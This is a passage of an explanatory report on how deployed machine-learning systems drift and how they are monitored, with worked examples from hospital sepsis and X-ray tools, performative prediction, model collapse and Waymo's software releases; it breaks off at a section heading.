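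### Alarms for harmful changes only

A hospital that has stated its requirement can test directly whether the model still meets it. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test that raises an alarm only when the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, not whenever the data change.

The difficulty is that staff want to look at the results continually. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm is reasonable once. If staff repeat it on 20 separate monthly batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence limits that hold at every moment at once, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, however often anyone looks. The alarm rule is:

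lower limit on current error > upper limit on original error + tolerance

Suppose the model was wrong on 10% of 1,000 test cases, the tolerance is 5 points, and the hospital accepts a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm, split equally between the two limits. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, puts the upper limit on the original error at 14.3%, so the lower limit on the current error must exceed 19.3% to raise an alarm. If the true error rate rises to 30%, the hospital needs about 160 new cases with known answers to detect the change. If it rises to 20%, the hospital needs about 37,000. Repeated checking raises these numbers because the lower limit has to hold at every check, but Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter limits that need fewer cases than Hoeffding's. A larger original test set also helps. With 10,000 cases, the uncertainty about the original error would fall from 4.3 points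 to 1.4.

When the data keep drifting, the test applies to the average error since launch, so years of good results can hide a recent failure, as with DDM. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of these tests does. The method works with labels that arrive late or in batches, but it can't raise an alarm until they arrive.

Newer work tries to shorten this wait. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a second model, trained to predict where the first one goes wrong, to estimate the errors that can't yet be measured. This can work for a new scanner or a different mix of patients if the second model can still identify the hard cases. Like any method that doesn't use the true answers, it can't detect concept drift.

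*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) keeps the limit on false alarms and aims to detect harmful shifts sooner. Prediction-powered methods combine many estimated answers with a few true ones:

error estimate = average estimated error on all cases + average of (true error − estimated error) on labelled cases

A second model might estimate that a system has a 12% error rate on 10,000 scans. If it estimates 11% on 500 labelled scans where the true rate is 15%, its estimate there is 4 percentage points too low. Adding those 4 points to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 16%. Because the correction uses true answers, it can reveal concept drift.

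However, the labelled cases must represent all the others, and those from a hospital that follows up only the patients it flagged do not. The hospital could check some cleared patients at random, but this is slow when the disease is rare. At the second hospital, 2 of every 884 cleared patients are ill, so a check of 100 cleared patients a month would find one missed case every four or five months. If the model's sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, the same check would find about one a month, and staff would need several months of results to tell whether the increase was due to chance.

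## What happens when a system's decisions change the data it learns from?

When a hospital follows up only the patients its model flags, staff learn only those patients' diagnoses. A decision can also change the outcome. If a bank rates an applicant as risky and charges a high interest rate, the higher payments make default more likely. A traffic forecast can make itself wrong, because drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions that affect outcomes performative, and ask what happens when developers keep retraining on the resulting data.

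### When retraining settles

Suppose a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and gives a better place on the page to those with high predictions, so people watch them for longer. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, uses this example. If the platform predicts θ minutes for a video, let the actual time be:

average outcome = 10 + εθ

The 10 minutes come from the video itself, and ε is the strength of the feedback. Predicting the average outcome minimizes squared error, so each retraining puts the last prediction into this formula and uses the result as the next prediction. A negative ε describes self-defeating forecasts, like the one about the clear road.

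| ε | Start | 1st retrain | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.75 | Settles at 20 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 10 | 22 | 36.4 | 53.7 | Grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 6.25 | Settles at about 6.7 |
| −1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | Alternates for ever |

With ε = 0.5, a prediction of 20 minutes produces an average of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 minutes, so retraining no longer changes the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues call this a stable point. With ε = 1.2, every extra minute in the prediction adds 1.2 minutes to the average, so each retraining changes the prediction by more than the one before.

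For models in general, they prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if:

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how far the data distribution moves when the parameters change by one unit. This movement is measured as the average distance the data points would have to travel to turn the old distribution into the new one. γ is the minimum curvature of the error as a function of the parameters, and β limits how fast the slope of the error changes when the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the video example, γ and β are both 2, so the feedback must be between −1 and 1 for that distance to shrink.

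The theorem applies only when the error has a single well-defined minimum, which isn't the case for neural networks. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it doesn't cover drift from any other cause. Perdomo and colleagues give counterexamples in which retraining never converges because one of the conditions on ε, γ and β fails.

Strong feedback need not be hopeless. Hardt adds a penalty δθ² to the error, which changes the retraining rule to:

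new θ = (10 + εθ) / (1 + δ)

With ε = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, predictions settle at 33.3 minutes instead of growing without limit. But people then watch for 50 minutes on average, so the stable prediction is far too low. Hardt argues that the videos are still ranked correctly, which is enough for a platform that only has to sort them. That is true if the feedback is equally strong for every video, but differences in feedback can change the order. Without the penalty, a video worth 10 minutes with feedback of 0.5 settles at 20, while one worth 9 minutes with feedback of 0.6 settles at 22.5 and overtakes it. Even a correct ranking is not enough for a hospital, which needs to know the actual risk.

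### Stable is not the same as best

In the video example, 20 is also the best possible prediction, because it is right on average and the random variation around it doesn't depend on what the platform predicts. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. To apply their example to videos, suppose the platform predicts that viewers will finish good videos with probability 0.5 + θ and poor ones with probability 0.5 − θ, while the true probabilities are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ.

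At the stable point, θ = 0.25, the platform predicts that 75% of viewers will finish a good video, and 75% do. The average squared error is 0.1875. Raising θ to 1/3 lowers the error to 0.1833, even though the platform then predicts 83% and only 77% finish. The exaggerated prediction makes the outcomes more one-sided and therefore easier to predict.

The "best" model in this sense has the lowest error on the data it brings about, but its effects may not be good for the people involved. A bank that chose its model this way could end up with more defaults among its risky borrowers, because the model's error would be lower if those defaults were more certain.

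### When a warning prevents the illness

In medicine, a good warning often looks wrong afterwards because treatment prevents what it predicted. Suppose a model warns doctors when patients on a ward are about to deteriorate, with the same error rates as the scan model. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without treatment. The model flags 90 of them, along with 90 patients who would not deteriorate. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and the treatment prevents deterioration in two thirds of the 90 who would otherwise have deteriorated.

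| | Without treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and deteriorated | 90 | 30 |
| Flagged and stayed well | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged and deteriorated | 10 | 10 |
| Not flagged and stayed well | 810 | 810 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 75% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 50% | 17% |

The 60 patients whom the warnings saved now count as false alarms. If the hospital retrains on these records, the new model estimates a 17% risk for patients with such signs instead of 50%. If doctors act only on risks above 20%, they stop treating such patients, who deteriorate again, and the next retraining restores the warnings. The predictions alternate as in the table of video predictions, but here patients are harmed in every second period.

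Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how acting on a model's predictions can distort its measured performance. They used a published model that predicts deterioration on hospital wards, and changed the records as if doctors had treated some of the flagged patients and the treatment had sometimes worked. As treatment became more frequent and worked more often, the model's apparent AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions had not changed. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients who deteriorated tended to have lower scores than those who stayed well. This happened in the simulation because treatment had prevented high-scoring patients from deteriorating.

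### When a false alarm comes true

The feedback can also hide a model's mistakes. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction look correct. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with records of about 31,000 intensive care stays in Boston, where about 10% of patients died. They set the model to raise false alarms for 20% of survivors. Whenever it raised one, they changed the patient's label from "survived" to "died", then updated the model on the altered records.

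If doctors always followed the model, the false alarm rate kept rising with each update. AUC hardly changed, because the model still ranked patients in much the same order while the cut-off shifted. Without feedback, a random forest updated every year beat one that was never updated, but with feedback it did worse.

Logistic regression models that followed the usual advice to favour recent data, learning only from the latest batch or the past year, had some of the steepest rises in false alarms. Refitting on all data, including the original training set, led to one of the smallest. False alarms also rose more slowly when doctors sometimes overruled the model. Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis, and few false alarms in a real hospital would be fatal.

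*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) argues that a model can keep a good score while it harms patients, and that a drop in its ability to tell ill patients from healthy ones may be a sign that it is helping.

### One model spoils another's data

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate doctors giving effective treatment in response to models' predictions. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Vaid and colleagues varied how often doctors followed the model and how well the treatment worked, and measured how much specificity fell with sensitivity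 held at 90%.

After being retrained once, a model that predicted death lost 9–39% specificity. At the first of the two hospitals in the scan example, each percentage point lost would mean nine more false alarms per 1,000 patients. A new model for predicting death lost 8–15% specificity if the hospital had already been using a model that predicted kidney injury. Kidney injury can lead to death, so by preventing some injuries, use of the kidney model had changed the link between patients' early signs and their survival. When both models were in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1–28%.

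The ranges are wide because the results depend heavily on the doctors and the treatment, and Vaid and colleagues note that hospitals rarely know either in advance. No method of updating worked well in every case. All three studies simulated the doctors' responses, so they show how large the effect could be but don't measure it on a real ward.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sometimes the decision leaves the outcome unknown. A bank, for example, only learns whether applicants repay if it lends to them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

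Suppose a bank rejects anyone with a predicted default risk above 20%. Its model puts self-employed applicants at 30%, but only 10% would default. The bank rejects all of them, so it never receives the data that would correct the mistake. If the model had put a group at 10% when the true risk was 30%, the bank would have lent to them and soon noticed the losses. Retraining therefore tends to correct mistakes that lead the bank to approve risky applicants and keep those that lead it to reject safe ones.

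Selective labels also make the model look better than it is. If the hospital in the scan example tests only flagged patients, it finds the 90 ill people the model caught and none of the 10 the model missed, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 100% instead of 90%. The same model's sensitivity appeared to be 75% when treatment changed the outcomes. A hospital can't interpret either figure without knowing which effect produced it.

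The missing data can grow with each round. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes loops in which a group's share of the training data shrinks to nothing. Adam and colleagues cite a 2018 policing study by Ensign and others, in which a model sent officers to districts in proportion to the crimes found there. Officers find more crime where there are more officers. In the study's mathematical model, even a slight difference between two districts' true crime rates eventually sent all officers to the district with the higher rate.

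### Finding out what would have happened

The most direct remedy is a held-out group, a small random share of cases in which the system's prediction has no effect. A bank can lend to a few applicants it would normally reject and see whether they repay. A hospital can hide a model's warnings for a few patients and compare the model's predictions with those patients' outcomes.

Hiding the hospital model's warnings to learn this may harm some patients. If a hospital with 10,000 patients hides the warnings for 5% of them, 50 of those 500 patients would deteriorate, and the model would have flagged 45 of the 50. At the success rate in the earlier example, warnings could have prevented up to 30 of these cases, or fewer if doctors noticed some of them on their own. In return, the hospital would know the model's sensitivity to within about 8 percentage points.

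As long as nobody knows whether the warnings help, this comparison is no worse than any other medical trial. Ansari and colleagues point out that the objection becomes stronger once doctors rely on the model and its use becomes standard care. It therefore makes sense to run the comparison when a model is first introduced, though the result may not hold years later.

*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) describes comparing patients just above and just below the risk cut-off, which avoids withholding warnings at random. These patients have almost the same risk, but only those above the cut-off are meant to get the treatment, so a difference in their outcomes suggests the treatment's effect. The design also allows for changes to the cut-off. A patient with a 12% risk might be treated when the cut-off is 10% but not after it rises to 15%.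 The comparison is most trustworthy near the cut-off and less informative about the patients at highest risk, whom the warnings are mainly for.

Hospitals can also record which patients a prediction affected, as Vaid recommends in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*. Developers could then leave those patients out when they retrain the model. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, dropping every flagged patient from the new data worked better than dropping only the doubtful ones, but it removes most of the ill patients, who are already rare. Adding the treatment to the model as an input can also backfire. Because doctors treat the sickest patients, the model may associate treatment with danger and predict a higher risk for patients whom the treatment protects.

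Ansari and colleagues instead correct the scores with an estimate of how many illnesses the model prevented. With all quantities as shares of all patients:

true sensitivity = 1 − (unflagged and ill) / (all recorded ill + prevented)

true share of correct alarms = (flagged and ill + prevented) / flagged

In the ward example, 4% of patients are recorded as ill and another 6% are prevented cases. The first formula gives 1 − 0.01/0.10 = 90%, and the second gives (0.03 + 0.06)/0.18 = 50%. Both results match the true figures. To estimate the prevented cases, the hospital needs to know how many more patients received the treatment because of the model and how well the treatment works.

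That second number is hard to estimate reliably outside a trial. The hospital has to compare treated and untreated patients who are alike in every way that matters, and no test can prove that they are. If it estimated that the model prevented 45 illnesses when the true number was 60, it would calculate a sensitivity of 88%, close to the true value, but would put the share of correct alarms at 42% instead of 50%. In simulations with a million artificial patients, the corrected scores closely followed the true ones. The method covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, and assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alarms.

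### Training on text that models wrote

Language models also change their future training data, because people publish text that the models write. Model collapse is the loss of quality that can follow when new models learn from the output of older ones.

When a model learns from its predecessor's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose the predecessor uses a certain word in one sentence per 1,000 on average, and the new model learns only from a random sample of 1,000 of its sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. If none does, the new model never uses the word, and neither do its successors.

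Common things also become less varied. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) examined a bell curve that each generation fits to samples from the one before. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) explains that the curve's variance tends to zero, so eventually every sample is the same. With n samples and the standard formula for fitting the curve, each generation multiplies the average variance by 1 − 1/n. With 100 samples, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500.

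This assumes that developers throw away all earlier data each time. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers could keep it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes this approach as training each model on the original human data plus everything that earlier models produced. The rare word then stays in the training set, though its share keeps shrinking. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating data keeps the error under control, and that adding new human data in each round also prevents collapse.

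Dohmatob and colleagues disagree, and found that collapse persists even in mixed data. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Part of the dispute is over what "collapse" means. Shumailov and colleagues describe a model that loses almost everything it learned, whereas a model that stops improving as its data grow may still be very good, so both results can be true.

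In Hardt's analysis, if each new training set is 10% new human text and 90% text from the latest model, the gap between the model and human text shrinks by a tenth every round, and only about a tenth of it is left after 22 rounds. If developers instead add the same mixture to all the earlier data, the gap still shrinks, but a tenfold reduction takes about ten billion times as many rounds. Keeping all the data therefore preserves what the first model learned but corrects its errors very slowly. Hardt's calculation leaves out sampling error, which causes the losses in the bell curve, so it can't show how much human text a real model needs. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that the share of human text must stay high enough, but the safe share may differ between models.

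Model-written data can also be useful if something outside the model checks it. Chen and colleagues, for example, trained a model on those of its own answers that matched known solutions. The solutions supplied information that the model could not have gotten from its own output alone. Ordinary web text has no such check, and developers often can't tell which of it a model wrote.

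## How reliable have medical diagnostic systems been over time?

A medical model may do worse at a hospital than its maker promised because it fails to transfer or because it decays. It fails to transfer if it never works properly there because the patients, machines or record-keeping differ from those in its training data. It decays if it works there at first and then gets worse. The two problems are easy to confuse. To show decay, researchers need at least two measurements made in the same way at the same hospital.

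### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The first version was a regression model that used the same fixed parameters at every hospital.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

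Epic disputed the study. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Part of the gap between the two results may therefore come from different definitions of sepsis.

The 2021 study doesn't show that Epic's sepsis model decayed, because it compared the model with its developer's figures, not with an earlier result at the same hospital. Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, nevertheless present the case as a clear illustration of decay. They also write that the model found only 7% of sepsis cases, but in the study it found about a third. They link its poor performance to the change from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 definition, which happened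 in 2016, two years before Epic released the model. The model may therefore have been out of date when it was released, which is different from decaying over time.

Results from other hospitals suggest that the model did not transfer well. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

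*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms, of which 81% were less accurate on data from other places. Nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC. These figures compare places rather than years, so they don't show that medical AI gets worse over time, although people sometimes cite them as evidence that it does.

### The second version at four health systems

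Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It uses many small decision trees, and each hospital trains it on its own records using the Sepsis-3 definition, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Epic also addressed criticisms of the first version's design, which used antibiotics as an input, so its predictions could partly reflect what doctors already suspected.

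*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The updated model triggered the alerts while the old one scored the same patients in the background. For each system, the researchers found the cut-off that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
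|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC, new version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version was better than the old one on every measure at all four hospitals. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the same score still meant different things at different hospitals, even after local training. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer.

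The last row of the table makes the results less impressive. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients whose sepsis began in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this left 69.9% of these cases, and the model caught 60% of those, or about 42% of the total.

The diagnoses also depended partly on what doctors did, because a patient counted as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert that prompted those steps could therefore raise its own chance of being counted as correct. This effect was probably small here, because the number of diagnoses stayed close to its past level and the hospitals already had alerts from the old version.

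The study can't show whether the new version gets worse over time. Each health system's data covered the first two to eighteen months after it introduced the model, and the researchers reported one result for the whole period. The old version's lowest AUC in data from 2023 to 2025 was slightly above the 0.63 in the 2021 study, but this is only weak evidence against a steep decline because the two studies selected their patients differently.

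### Spring 2020

Better evidence of change over time comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off its Epic sepsis alerts because nurses said they were getting too many. Finlayson and others discussed the case in a 2021 letter on distribution shift in medicine.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted sepsis alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after.

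Part of this rise came from a 35% fall in the number of patients after hospitals cancelled planned operations. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the rate to 14%. The other 6 percentage points came from 410 additional alerts a day.

Nobody checked whether these alerts were correct. Many may have correctly flagged very ill patients, since more than a quarter of hospital patients with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is caused by a virus. Michigan may therefore have been right to switch the alerts off even if the model was as accurate as before.

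Nurses noticed this change without a drift detector, but a simple one would probably have caught it too. Al-Horani and Tadesse (2026), in *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems*, propose limits for several warning signs, including the population stability index. This divides cases into groups and compares the size of each group at two times:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

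Al-Horani and Tadesse propose investigating if the index exceeds 0.1 and retraining if it exceeds 0.2. With just two groups, patients with and without an alert, a rise in the share with an alert from 9% to 21% gives an index of 0.12. That is enough to investigate but not to retrain, which seems sensible when a hospital has only three weeks of data on a new disease. With more groups, the index could be higher. They advise hospitals to adjust the limits to their own patients and tolerance for risk.

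### When the ranking is right but the risks are wrong

A model can keep ranking patients correctly while its risk estimates become less accurate, which is called calibration drift. Davis and colleagues measured it in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017). They trained seven models on 2003 records from US veterans' hospitals and tested them on records from the following nine years. All seven kept their ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients, so a hospital that tracked only AUC, which measures this ability, would not have noticed a problem. But all seven overstated the risk, and in the regression models this error grew over time.

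Developers can often repair calibration without retraining the whole model. They convert each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and then apply a correction:

corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

If a is 0 and b is 1, the predicted risks stay the same. The simplest repair adjusts only a, the intercept, which multiplies every patient's predicted odds of illness by the same number. This is the correct adjustment for label shift. For the scan model, the fall in prevalence from 10% to 2% multiplies the odds by about 0.18. This lowers the predicted risk for each alarm from 50% to 15.5%, the true figure at the second hospital.

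Changing the intercept moves all risks in the same direction, so it can't correct a model whose high risks are too high and whose low risks are too low. In that case, developers also adjust the slope, b. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a risk of 90% becomes 75% and a risk of 10% becomes 25%.

Neither repair changes how the model ranks patients, as long as the slope is positive, so the AUC stays the same. If the AUC has fallen, for example because a test result no longer means what it used to, developers have to refit the model by estimating all its parameters again from newer records.

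Refitting a model needs much more data than adjusting its intercept. To adjust the intercept, developers mainly need to know how common the illness now is, and 100 recent cases are enough to estimate that to within about 20%. Refitting a regression model with 90 inputs would mean estimating 90 weights from the same 100 cases. Refitting can also cause negative flips, where the new model gets cases wrong that the old one got right. So it makes sense to adjust the intercept first, then the slope, and to refit only if refitting clearly works better on patients whose data wasn't used to update the model.

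### New scanners and new diseases

Image models can also drift when a hospital changes its scanner or the scanner's software. Suppose 10% of X-rays from the old machine scored above the cut-off of 0.5, and 16% from the new one do, although the patients are much the same. The hospital then gets 60% more alarms as soon as it switches machines.

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) mentions a method by Roschewitz and others, unsupervised prediction alignment, that detects such changes from the model's predictions alone. The hospital could also use this idea to adjust its cut-off to the score that only 10% of X-rays from the new machine exceed, say 0.58. This requires no diagnoses, but it assumes the mix of patients has stayed the same. If the hospital opened a lung clinic in the same month, many of the extra alarms would be correct,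 and the new cut-off would suppress some of them.

Laboratories that examine tissue also differ in how they preserve, cut, stain and scan their samples, according to Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) in *High Time for Pathology AI*. They note that software can even out some differences in colour, but can't correct for a different range of diseases or a different way of labelling them.

Sometimes a model sees much the same kinds of images in use as in testing, but in different proportions. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* describes a model for diabetic eye disease that passes its tests on a wide range of images and is then used mainly at clinics with poorer equipment. Its average test result no longer applies at those clinics. The shift is hard to detect because hospitals often don't record the characteristics that distinguish one kind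 of image from another.

Tracking accuracy doesn't always reveal a change either. In experiments that Kore and colleagues published in 2024, it did not reveal the arrival of COVID-19, a real change in chest X-rays. A shift can matter even when accuracy holds up, because accuracy covers only the conditions that the test labels include, and a hospital would want to know that a new disease had appeared in its X-rays.

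### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested detecting harmful data shifts and repairing the model together, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They trained a model on data from 2010 to 2018 to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They then simulated its use on records from March 2019 to August 2020. Their detector compared the model's outputs for recent patients with those for earlier ones, so it did not require data on which patients had died.

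The detector found no shift when two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which shows heart damage, with a more sensitive one, although the change looked important. At another hospital, doctors ordered fewer of two other blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. The detector found a shift each time, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. Hospitals may therefore need to watch how often doctors order a test as well as how the laboratory performs it.

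The researchers found no shift when they compared the pandemic as a whole with earlier years, but they did find one in April 2020 when they used a 14-day window. Michigan switched off its alerts that month.

The study also found that models from academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but models from community hospitals did not work as well at academic ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on more and more data from community hospitals, it got steadily worse at the academic hospitals. A company that sells one model to both kinds of hospital could therefore improve it for some customers while making it worse for others.

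The researchers updated the model whenever the detector found a shift. This worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The same was not true in most of Dasari's artificial streams, perhaps because the alarms in Toronto were more reliable. Training on the previous 60 days of data gave the best results in Toronto, while longer training led to overfitting and catastrophic forgetting. The researchers appear to have chosen these settings using the same 18 months of data they used to measure the benefit, so a hospital that had to choose settings in advance might gain less.

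Subasri and colleagues report that updating raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with a locked model. This is hard to believe. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the locked model would have scored at most 0.56, hardly better than guessing, yet the same kind of model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the disease groups for which they give figures. Updating may well have helped, but probably by much less.

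### Monitoring X-ray tools without diagnoses

Luis and colleagues tested FAMOS, a service for hospitals that buy AI tools from outside companies. It processes the images inside each hospital and sends only summaries to a central dashboard. The test covered two commercial chest X-ray tools at two NHS trusts, organisations that run public hospitals in the UK, and used 898 old X-rays at one trust and 564 at the other. The researchers did not measure whether the tools were right, and several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind FAMOS.

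The service uses a patient's age and sex to estimate how likely the tool is to report each finding, such as a mass in the chest. It then uses a version of CUSUM to test whether the odds of a report have doubled or halved. At the first trust, most findings stayed stable, but one tool had three alarms and the other had one. Some of these alarms may be false, because each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests.

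The researchers have no such results for the second trust because the system kept the raw monitoring data for only 30 days and they tried to retrieve it too late. To detect a slow decline in performance, a hospital needs to keep its monitoring records for years.

FAMOS also tracks how often people agree with the tool. Four readers at each trust reviewed 180 X-rays apiece in ten sessions over three months, accepting or rejecting the tool's findings. Agreement did not rise at the first trust. At the second, the fitted trend implies an increase from about 70% to 83% over the ten sessions, though no individual reader changed enough to trigger an alarm.

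The companies had not updated their tools, so the readers had probably changed. They may have learned when the tool was right, or stopped checking it carefully. The study could not show which, because it had no independent diagnoses. This is a problem for any hospital that uses disagreement between the tool and its doctors as a warning sign, because the tool will seem to be improving if doctors start to accept its mistakes.

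### X-rays that no radiologist reads

If a tool reports X-rays on its own, no person checks its decisions. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for the UK, which has too few radiologists. The tool would report X-rays it classifies as normal and send the rest to a radiologist. UK rules currently require a person to sign off each report. In studies of such tools, sensitivity exceeded 99%, but at that setting they classified only 28–67% of normal X-rays as normal.

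When a radiologist reads every X-ray, the hospital can compare each report with the tool's answer. If the tool starts to miss tumours, disagreements become more frequent. Under autonomous reporting, nobody makes this comparison for the X-rays the tool has cleared, which are the only ones where it could have missed a disease. Radiologists would still see its false alarms, so the hospital could notice if those increased, but not if the tool began to miss more diseases. Nash and colleagues doubt that incident reports would make up for the missing comparison, because staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

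They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays the tool has cleared. The sample would have to be large. If radiologists find no missed disease in n X-rays, the hospital can be 95% confident that the tool's miss rate among cleared X-rays is below r, provided that:

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/r

To show that the tool misses disease in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cleared X-rays, radiologists would have to read about 3,000 cleared X-rays and find no missed disease. Suppose a hospital takes 50,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 30,000 are normal. At the specificities above, the tool would clear between 8,400 and 20,100 of the normal ones. Auditing 3,000 a year would therefore cancel out 15–36% of the reading the tool was meant to save. An audit spread over a year would also be slow to reveal a sudden failure. The hospital could detect one sooner by checking more X-rays just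 after it installs a new scanner or new software.

The radiologists should not know that the tool has cleared the X-rays they are checking, since that might make them less careful. Mixing these X-rays into their ordinary work would also let them keep seeing normal lungs, which Nash and colleagues think they need to stay confident about what is normal. The audit also requires an agreed definition of "normal", which doesn't exist yet. Some studies exclude any long-standing change, such as an old scar, while others allow minor ones. If the radiologist and the tool use different definitions, the audit will count harmless disagreements as missed disease.

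## How reliable have self-driving cars been as their software changes?

Self-driving cars make their mistakes in public and their sensors record them, whereas a hospital may never find out that its X-ray tool has missed a tumour. But fatal crashes are so rare per mile that measuring how often one version of the software causes them would usually take far longer than the company keeps that version in use. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has described how it changes its software, and US safety agencies have documented a fault that appeared after one such change.

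### How a fleet learns

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a cycle that starts with recordings of the fleet's drives. A model called the Critic searches them for poor driving. Waymo then generates better ways of handling the same situations and trains the Driver, the model that plans the car's path, on these. The new version drives in a simulator, where the Critic checks whether the fault is gone. Waymo sends it to the fleet only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo also trains the Driver in the simulator by reinforcement learning.

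The models Waymo trains first are too large to run in a car, so it trains smaller ones to imitate them. A smaller model can still make different decisions from the large one in individual cases, so good results from the large model are not enough to approve the smaller one.

The cars do not generally retrain themselves on the road. Waymo never says this outright, but it describes every improvement as going through central training and a safety review before reaching a car, and its recall filings refer to dated releases that it installs across the fleet. Each car therefore effectively runs a locked model between releases. Its behaviour can still change because the cars also use detailed maps, which Waymo updates continuously, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

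When self-driving cars' software is trained centrally, every car can benefit from what happened to one, but all the cars also share any fault in a release.

### Testing a release before it drives

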